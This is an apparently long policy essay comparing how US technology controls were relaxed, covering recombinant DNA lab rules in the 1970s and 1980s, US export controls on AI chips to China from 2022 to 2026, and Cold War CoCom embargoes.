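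Unlike the foreign supercomputers that American officials cited, this was a specific foreign experiment that Americans were not allowed to do at the same level of containment. But Britain's requirements for laboratories were stricter than NIH's. EMBO used each side's rules to loosen the other's. It had pressed NIH to relax its rules, and once NIH did, it warned that stricter European rules would put European scientists at a disadvantage.

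In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and a federal committee recommended applying the guidelines to private industry. More than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Scientists who had called for the pause now lobbied against legislation, citing the new view of K-12. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) warned that the experts judging the risk had careers and business interests at stake. *Molecular Politics*, Wright's history of the American and British rules, likewise describes a contest among interest groups for control of the technology.

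That objection has some merit, because NIH funded the research it was regulating and many of its advisers wanted to do the experiments. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board whose members had less to gain, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Its recommendation supports the 1976 rules more than the later relaxation.

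Companies had less reason to press for changes to the guidelines because the guidelines did not bind them. Commercial interest in the technique began early. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976. Companies' influence is easiest to see in large-scale production. They voluntarily submitted plans to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that made human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins, and NIH approved the plans. By 1983, 51 companies had registered safety committees with NIH. Following the guidelines probably helped companies persuade Congress and local governments that a law was unnecessary.

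New evidence about the hazard was probably necessary for the relaxation, since NIH would have found it hard to lower the standards publicly while its own specialists still feared an epidemic. Competition and lobbying made officials more willing to accept that evidence quickly and apply it broadly. Evidence could settle more here than in the export cases because the main uncertainty was biological, and researchers could test in mice whether a bacterium was infectious. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to find out what a Chinese weapons institute would do with a faster computer.

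### What survived

In 1981 David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded. They were still mandatory in 2014, when Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* said they also covered synthetic DNA. Local safety committees also remained, probably because they were little burden once the strictest laboratory requirements had been removed and they let NIH supervise unfamiliar experiments without banning them.

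The strictest remaining rules cover experiments that the evidence about K-12 did not show to be safe. The NIH guidelines (2002) required approval from NIH and a local committee before anyone cloned a gene for a toxin that kills half of test animals at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be seven millionths of a gram. A bacterium that makes a toxin this strong could kill a laboratory worker without spreading to anyone else. The Falmouth argument, that one added gene could not make K-12 spread like an epidemic germ, did not address that risk.

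## AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. In October 2022 the US government began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, then allowed sales of two Nvidia chips it had blocked. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again. Unlike NIH in the recombinant DNA case, the Commerce Department did not justify relaxing the chip controls by saying the danger was smaller than it had feared.

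The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends the department's controls by arguing that China could use AI models trained on these chips to design better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to plan military operations faster and more accurately. The table lists the main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | Tighter |
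| October 2023 | More chips and more countries covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips | Tighter, on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip blocked | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce declines to enforce the January rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| Late 2025 | President Trump approves the H200 for China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the H200 | Looser |
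| November 2026 | Limits on data centres abroad that serve Chinese firms; January 2025 rule repealed | Mostly tighter |

### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it crossed two lines. One was a processing score of 4,800. The other was the speed at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, 600 gigabytes a second. Since 2023 the rules have called the processing score total processing performance, or TPP:

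TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers the chip works on.

Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same score. TPP is a theoretical figure based only on the hardware, like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s.

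Because the controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, Nvidia could make a legal version of the H100 by slowing its connections without reducing its processing power. It sold this version, the H800, to Chinese customers for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s and another Nvidia chip, the H20, for most of the work of training the models that surprised American officials in early 2025.

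In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, saying it had learned that chips outside the rule could train AI models almost as well as those it covered. A processing test alone would have let a company replace one chip scoring 4,800 with three scoring 1,600 each. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule now also covers small chips with as much processing power per square millimetre as a large one.

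| Data-centre chips covered since 2023 | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence needed, and officials presume they will refuse it |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

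Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power on a chip of the same size, 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold.

The H20 was weak at training but strong at inference, which means running a trained model. To produce each word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so fast memory can matter more than processing power, and Nvidia had kept the H20's memory fast. IFP estimated that the chip was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. Inference became more important from late 2024, when companies began selling models that do far more of it to improve their answers, and began using it to produce training data. The threshold, set for an earlier way of building AI, limited processing power but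 not memory speed.

### The worldwide rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model's developer does not publish them. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

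In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the decision to protests from industry and American allies. Nvidia had strongly opposed the rule. The administration abandoned the rule before experience could show that it was unnecessary, so industry and diplomatic pressure explain the decision better than any change in the danger.

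The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile the old rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced. It had absorbed several earlier requirements, and companies were unsure which of them still applied. Under one, a Chinese company needed a licence for advanced chips even if it installed them outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement created a gap in this requirement, and that nobody knows how many chips went through it. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated in guidance that the requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

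This relaxation seems to have been unintentional. When the government dropped a global licensing system, it also weakened a rule aimed at China that it had not said it wanted to weaken.

### The H20, blocked and released

By spring 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP calculated that these orders would more than double China's stock of the chip.

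The H20 was below the performance thresholds, but a separate rule barred the export of many ordinary chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that exceeds a set performance level within about 1,200 cubic metres. IFP calculated that to stay below that level, the three companies would have had to spread their chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. AI companies cluster their chips instead, because training works best when the chips are close together. In April the government told Nvidia that the exports violated the supercomputer rule, and the sales stopped.

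In July Nvidia said the US government had promised to license sales of the same chip, to the same customers, that it had blocked three months earlier. The following month Trump announced that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and case-by-case licensing

In late 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the export-control threshold of 4,800.

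BIS did not raise that line. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, still requires a licence for every such chip but changes how officials judge the application. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, they no longer presume refusal and decide each case on its merits. To qualify, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

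- American customers will not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment in the United States.

The last condition, testing in the United States, also let the government charge a 25% import tariff, which Trump announced the same week. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally enter the United States. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes the tariff and the export rule as fitting together closely. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips were routed through the United States.

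BIS's stated reason for the rule is that the United States needs to keep its technological superiority and its lead in AI. BIS did not argue that China could already buy comparable chips elsewhere, although foreign availability is the usual ground for relaxing a control. The rule's conditions protect American customers from a shortage, which BIS would have had little reason to do if it thought such chips were plentiful.

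The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese government approval. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

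These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion divided among 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, but the much weaker H20 was priced at about $12,000 in the 2025 order. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The original controls applied to shipments and did not clearly stop this. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at this practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later.

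Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. This is small compared with the largest AI computing cluster in early 2025, which had roughly 200,000 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between sites.

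The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the customer is an American company, because someone might pass the chips on to China.

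The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had enforced these requirements, so the repeal relaxed controls only on paper.

The rule's timing was partly due to a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. Megaspeed was under scrutiny for possible illegal diversion of chips to China, and says it complies with all relevant laws. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been the main advocates of selling chips to China as a strategy and that the revelations had cast doubt on their argument,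 according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

BIS had been considering such controls before the scandal. It asked for comments on controlling rented computing power in October 2023, and its May 2026 guidance had already tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad. The scandal probably changed who made the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not done so. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

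The day after the release, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the halt as the end of the H200 arrangement, but the summary of the new rule lists no change to the January licensing policy, so Nvidia could still apply to sell the chips. Beijing's import limits had already made those sales uncertain, and politics in Washington had turned against them. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

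### Did Chinese chips make the control pointless?

Some argue that if China can make enough good AI chips of its own, an American ban loses Nvidia sales and achieves little. They can point to the large share of the Chinese market that domestic chipmakers have gained. Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers, were set to dominate AI server sales in China by June 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). In July, Chinese chips passed 50% of the home market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei's head, Eric Xu, has said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to establish (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*).

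Market share is a poor measure of supply when a government blocks one of the suppliers. Suppose Chinese firms sell 100 chips and Nvidia sells 300, giving Chinese firms a 25% share. If export controls and Beijing's own limits then cut Nvidia's sales to 80, the Chinese share rises to 56% even though Chinese firms make no more chips than before.

Production and performance figures suggest the opposite. In spring 2025, IFP estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's speed at inference and about half the H20's. IFP also estimated that Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs, and many of those parts were foreign. Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. It had also stockpiled about a year's supply of advanced memory before controls on it took effect.

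A million chips, each with 60% of the performance of an H100, would match about 600,000 H100s. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, the H200s in storage there in November 2026 could provide at least as much computing power as all the chips Huawei could have built from that stockpile.

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia was still wide in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips were both slower and fewer. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. At that ratio, Nvidia could match Huawei's output by sending China about 4% of its own output. The estimate leaves out other Chinese makers such as Cambricon, but they would have to be several times Huawei's size to change the conclusion.

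The official test for foreign availability counts only China's military needs, which may be far smaller than the demands of ByteDance and Alibaba. IFP concluded that Chinese supply failed the test partly because AI companies wanted more chips than Huawei could make. But the Chinese military could presumably take priority for the available chips, so the shortage alone might not mean that supply fails the test. Chinese chips also still fall short on quality. Commercial demand matters too, because the American government worried that companies would train powerful models that the military could then use.

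Chinese supply also depends partly on what Washington allows. Somala and Bye found that export controls hold back the changes Huawei most needs to increase production. Unlike the computer thresholds of the 1990s, the chip controls also restrict the tools and memory that a foreign rival would need.

Chinese supply also does not explain the timing. Huawei did not overtake the H20 between April and July 2025, when the US government reversed its position on the chip. Expected competition is harder to dismiss as a cause, because officials could reasonably have worried about Huawei's position in 2030 and wanted to take customers from it early. But that reasoning would apply even if Chinese chips were useless today.

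### Smuggling and rented computing power

A second argument for loosening is that China gets the chips anyway. AI chips are small enough to smuggle. IFP described the smuggling networks as virtually unchecked, because the US government had no effective way to track chips after export. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced.

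These leaks are weak evidence that control is impossible. The second happened because the government chose not to enforce a rule. Smuggling a few hundred chips also doesn't give anyone a frontier data centre, which needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, a large supply of electricity and engineers to keep it running, and is hard to hide. If smuggling had met China's needs, its largest companies would not have tried to place a $16 billion order for a chip designed to be legal.

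BIS did not cite smuggling as a reason for the January 2026 rule, and when officials discussed leaks in May and November, they responded by tightening the controls. IFP proposed another remedy, chips that confirm which country they are in by measuring how long their signals take to reach known servers. If that worked, the control would be easier to enforce, and smuggling would be a weaker argument for dropping it.

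### Nvidia's argument and the trade talks

Huang argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Programmers write AI software for a particular maker's chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to help Huawei improve its software, and Nvidia can spend the income on research. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made much the same argument when the H20 returned in 2025, saying that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers hooked on American technology.

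Beijing's behaviour both supports and undermines the argument that selling American chips to China slows China's own chip industry. Beijing restricted the H200 because it feared dependence on American chips, so it evidently expected Nvidia's sales to have that effect. But it could also refuse the chips, so Washington cannot decide how dependent China becomes. Chinese companies bought some H200s when they needed them, and their government blocked the larger volumes that might have hurt Huawei. This lets China ease its most urgent shortages while it continues to build its own replacements for American chips.

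Trade bargaining fits the dates better. In July 2025 Lutnick told Reuters that the return of the H20 was part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi, and AsiaOne describes the result as a licensing agreement negotiated by the two governments. Even the November 2026 rule came out as Trump was leaving for another meeting with Xi, and Reuters noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings.

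Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks probably worked together. The company had sought access to China throughout. Its lobbying failed in April 2025 but succeeded when the President also wanted something from Beijing and the sales would bring the government money, first through a share of revenue and then through a tariff. Trump might have offered Xi some other concession if Nvidia had not lobbied for this one, and he would have had no occasion to grant Nvidia's request without the talks. There is no sign that new defences or a lower estimate of the danger played any part. The research that IFP described, on how much AI development now depended on inference, made chips like the H20 look more sensitive than they had in 2023.

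### The best cases on each side

The argument for the H200 policy is stronger than the usual complaint about lost sales. Under a ban that leaks, China still gets some chips, and the United States doesn't know who has them. Licensed sales require a named buyer, laboratory tests and screening of remote users. The volume cap guaranteed American customers at least two H200s for every one that went to China, and the deal excluded Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. In return, Washington gained something in trade talks, collected a tariff and took some business from Huawei. The United States may lose little by selling the previous generation of chips if it stays a generation ahead.

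However, computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Nvidia can also sell every chip it makes, so a sale to China mostly moves computing power there from the United States and earns the company little extra. The rule tried to prevent this by protecting American customers, but TSMC's factories have limited capacity, and it is hard to prove that a given production slot would not have gone to an American order. Being a generation behind also matters less if a company can buy more of the older chips and connect them, as Chinese weapons laboratories could with ordinary computers in 2000. The decision is hard to reverse because chips already in China will keep working even if BIS bans further sales.

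The second case seems stronger on the evidence as of late 2026. The first depends on China becoming dependent, which Beijing was preventing, and on screening by Chinese companies that American officials would have had trouble checking. The 4% figure is the strongest evidence for the second case, because it suggests that sales far below the cap could have outweighed several years of Huawei's growth. But this judgement assumes that the ban would have held. If Chinese companies could have kept renting the same chips in Malaysia, the H200 sales would have added much less than they appear to.

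### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The government has also used export controls on AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

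The reasons are much less clear. The executive order shows that the administration wanted to examine powerful models early. Judging from the dates, officials may have used export controls to get time or access that the order only invited companies to give. It is unclear what danger they saw in these two models, or whether they relied on the control on model weights. That control was still in the regulations in June, although Commerce had said it would not enforce the rule that created it. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework.

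The return of the models is just as hard to explain. Anthropic may have added safeguards, officials may have tested the models and found less danger than they expected, or the company may have agreed to terms that neither side has published. Any of these could have happened in nineteen days, but that is too little time for foreign companies to have caught up, or for banks, hospitals and power companies to have strengthened their defences against what the models could do.

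The order could take effect quickly because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, and the company can cut off their access. If Anthropic had published the weights, as several Chinese developers do, people around the world would have had their own copies, and withdrawing the models would have changed little.

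## What drove relaxation across the cases

In five of the seven cases, the reason officials gave for loosening a control only partly explained the decision, if it did at all. The exceptions are recombinant DNA, where specialists had concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and GPS, where the Pentagon had tested a substitute for the control. The table compares the stated reasons with those the evidence supports.

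| Control and how it loosened | Stated reason | What the evidence supports | Main opponents | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers: higher MTOPS thresholds, 1994–2002 | Such machines are sold worldwide and nobody can track them | Faster mass-market chips; company requests for the size of the last increase | Many in Congress | Partly, in 1997 |
| Encryption: moved to Commerce in 1996, key limits dropped 1998–2000 | Online commerce and the Pentagon's own needs, with product reviews kept | Bills in Congress that companies backed; the Pentagon's needs | FBI and NSA, until 1999 | No |
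| Satellites: moved to Commerce in 1992–1996 and again in 2014 | Allies treated them as civilian goods; later, foreign supply | Industry pressure in 1996; the Pentagon's change of position by 2012 | State and Defense in 1996 | Yes, in 1999, until 2014 |
| GPS: deliberate error switched off in 2000 | Low threat and tested regional jamming | Civilian demand for the direction, jamming for the date | Defense officials, until jamming worked | No |
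| Satellite images: looser limits in 2014 and 2020, conditions expired in 2023 | Similar images on sale elsewhere | A company's request in 2014; foreign supply and a campaign in 2020; expiry dates in 2023 | Israel, in 2020 | No |
| Recombinant DNA: weaker containment rules, 1978–1982 | The danger was smaller than feared | New expert judgement, hastened by foreign competition | Some biologists and outside critics | No |
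| AI chips: H20 allowed in 2025, case-by-case licences for the H200 in 2026 | Keeping the American lead in AI | Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying | Think tanks that favour strict controls | Partly, in November 2026 |

The table leaves out the Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, because the government has not explained why it restricted them or why it let them return.

### When a defence mattered

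GPS was the only case in which the government required a working defence before it relaxed controls. The 2020 imagery rule was a weaker version of the same idea, because its temporary restrictions normally ended after three years whether or not a defence was ready.

The promised defence against misuse of encryption consisted of tools that the agencies said they still had to develop. NIH had a safeguard ready, the weakened bacteria, but did not rely on it when it relaxed the rules. In the other three cases (supercomputers, satellites and AI chips), officials did not claim that anyone could counter the misuse they had feared.

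GPS was probably the exception because one department ran the satellites, faced the danger and could test the remedy. With export controls, the Commerce Department issues most of the licences, but the armed forces have to deal with any buyer who misuses the technology. Commerce therefore has little reason to wait for a defence, and the Pentagon can't easily make it wait.

### Real, forecast and home-made rivals

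Foreign competition was real in four cases: communications satellites, encryption, satellite images and recombinant DNA research. But it poorly predicted when a control would loosen. Communications satellites and satellite images of Israel stayed restricted for years after comparable foreign products went on sale.

Forecasts sometimes led officials to relax controls sooner. The 2002 computer threshold was based on servers that most of the named companies were not yet making, and the White House hoped an accurate GPS signal would discourage Galileo, which was still only planned. With AI chips, officials had more reason to worry about Huawei's future products than its current ones. Companies that want a rule changed can supply a forecast along with their request, as they did with the servers.

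The controls themselves created some of the competition. American rules helped the German encryption company Brokat win its first customers, encouraged Indian institutes to build their own computers, and gave Alcatel a reason to advertise satellites without American parts. These examples can't show how large the effect usually is. The best measurement comes from a 2007 US rule that required a licence for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use in China.

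Officials had planned to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review prompted by public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by an amount equal to 89.5% of their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

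The same firms then raised their spending on research and development by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that had been supplying them with controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the controlled technologies. The rule therefore achieved its purpose but also encouraged the domestic industry that would make it less effective.

Both findings need some care. Officials had considered foreign availability when they chose which goods to stop controlling, so the goods that stayed controlled were probably harder to buy elsewhere. Other suppliers might have filled the gap for more common products. Patent applications also can't show whether the new Chinese goods were as good as the American ones.

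### What companies could and could not decide

Companies pressed for looser rules in six of the seven cases. Often the rule was already likely to loosen, and the companies influenced when or by how much. Faster chips would have forced the computer thresholds up anyway, and the US government already favoured commercial imaging when DigitalGlobe asked for a looser limit. With GPS, by contrast, civilian demand set the direction and the Pentagon's tests determined the date.

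The best candidates for cases where companies also changed the direction of policy are satellites in 1996 and AI chips in 2025. But the companies had help in both cases, from the Commerce Department in 1996 and from a President who wanted something from Beijing in 2025. When they had no such ally, satellite makers complained for more than a decade before Congress acted, and Nvidia could not stop the government from blocking exports of its H20 chip in April 2025.

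Bargaining of this kind may become more common. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the United States increasingly imposes controls without its allies and then negotiates over them in trade deals. Lind and Mastanduno object that a government cannot keep weakening a rival's military if it trades away the controls meant to do so. The objection seems fair in the H20 case, because the security argument for the control did not change between April and July.

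### What set off the reversals

The US government reversed three of the relaxations, at least in part. Each reversal followed heavy news coverage of American technology reaching a rival through a named company. IBM and Sun computers turned up at weapons institutes in 1997, Loral and Hughes came under investigation over Chinese rockets in 1998, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 over a relationship that drew attention to Megaspeed. No new research in any of the three cases had shown that the technology was more dangerous than officials thought.

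All three reversals also took power from Commerce. The 1997 law let three other departments force a licence review, the 1998 law returned control of satellite exports to State, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the 2026 rule. A scandal over exports damages the department that promotes them, and rival agencies can then get changes they have wanted for years.

Congress has responded to the 2026 scandal much as it did to the earlier ones. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences, approved between December 2025 and May 2026, for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they show what the government was willing to allow, not what China received. ABC News' *What to know about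 Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Such scandals may do more damage when officials already doubt that they can tell civilian buyers from military ones. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that American controls on China tightened as this doubt grew. The Chinese government had drawn private companies closer to the state and mixed civilian with military industry, so officials came to suspect that goods licensed to a harmless buyer would reach the army. This explains the move to countrywide limits in 2022 well, but not the relaxations of 2025 and 2026, since China's civilian and military buyers had not become any easier to tell apart.

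The relaxations that lasted mostly had the support of the agency that would have to deal with misuse. The Pentagon recommended the GPS change, helped write the encryption policy and backed the second transfer of satellites, and the intelligence agencies supported sharper images. The first satellite transfer, which State and Defense opposed, lasted three years. Supercomputers fit this pattern less well, because the Pentagon had helped commission the study behind the 1996 thresholds but Congress still intervened. All three reversals concerned equipment or help going to China or Russia, which may also have mattered because such transfers are easier to turn into a scandal than a clearer GPS signal.

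### Deny the technology or outrun the rival

Scholars describe a long-running disagreement among American officials about which policy makes the country safer. In *Trading with the Enemy*, based on 199 interviews, Meijer (2016) argues that the United States can no longer contain China's military technology as it once did the Soviet Union's, because it has lost much of its ability to restrict what China obtains. Meijer identifies two coalitions: the "Control Hawks", who want to deny technology to China, and the "Run Faster" coalition, which wants simpler controls so that American companies can sell abroad, keep their factories and laboratories busy, and keep the armed forces ahead.

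The hawks were mainly in Congress, with some support in think tanks and among former and career Pentagon officials. Companies, like the Run Faster camp, pushed for looser controls, but mostly for commercial reasons, according to Alter's summary of Meijer's book in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (2025). Alter thinks this division concedes too much to the hawks, because it suggests that anyone who favours trade puts profit before security. Many supporters of détente in the 1970s believed that trade with the Soviet bloc would make the West safer.

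Alter also points out that the arguments for relaxation had hardly changed since the 1960s, and that people had been citing foreign supply since Japan became a major exporter of technology in the 1970s. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's public challenge to the hawks in the Pentagon was new. (Alter places this in the 1990s, but Gates did not take that office until 2006.) The satellite case supports this view, since the industry's arguments were much the same in 2012 as in 2000.

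Run Faster's argument depends on foreign sales paying for research that would not otherwise happen. Computer sales to China in 2004 were too small to matter much. The sums are far larger for AI chips, but Nvidia could already sell everything it made. The argument is stronger for satellites, where losing a few orders a year could hurt a manufacturer and the small suppliers that the Pentagon also relied on.

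The two camps also use some of the same language. Hull (2023), a former head of BIS who supported controls on China, told a congressional commission that the controls were "a time-limited solution" and that the United States also had to "run faster". The dispute is over how much time a control gains and what selling the technology would earn instead.

### How well did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all of them reasons not to expect much from controls on China. First, lists of banned goods grow, which makes them harder to enforce and tempts allies to ignore them. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Second, the Soviet Union got much of the technology anyway, through about 1,000 KGB agents, front companies and willing Western sellers. Third, controls damaged alliances even when the allies shared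 an enemy. When Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the companies to keep supplying it.

The first lesson seems to conflict with seven cases of relaxation, but Lind and Mastanduno's own examples suggest that controls tighten suddenly after a crisis and loosen more quietly in between. After the invasion of Afghanistan, politicians were outraged that Soviet units were using trucks from a factory with Western equipment, which nobody had previously considered strategic. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's exceptions had risen into the thousands a year without any change to its basic rules. Alter traces these to a promise the State Department made in the early 1950s to calm European governments. Members first used the exceptions for hardship cases, and later to build up export markets. Counting only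 changes in the rules therefore misses a good deal of relaxation.

Estimates of what CoCom achieved are rough. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, thought in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet espionage and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted stricter enforcement. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

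Others are more confident that the controls worked. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they later call its results mixed. A Jamestown Foundation paper (2023) gives export controls a key role in winning the Cold War, and mentions that visitors to Russia in 1989 found a society resembling America in the early 1950s. This resemblance is weak evidence, because central planning could have produced it without any embargo. For example, the Soviet Union legally bought 4,000 Xerox photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of its design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

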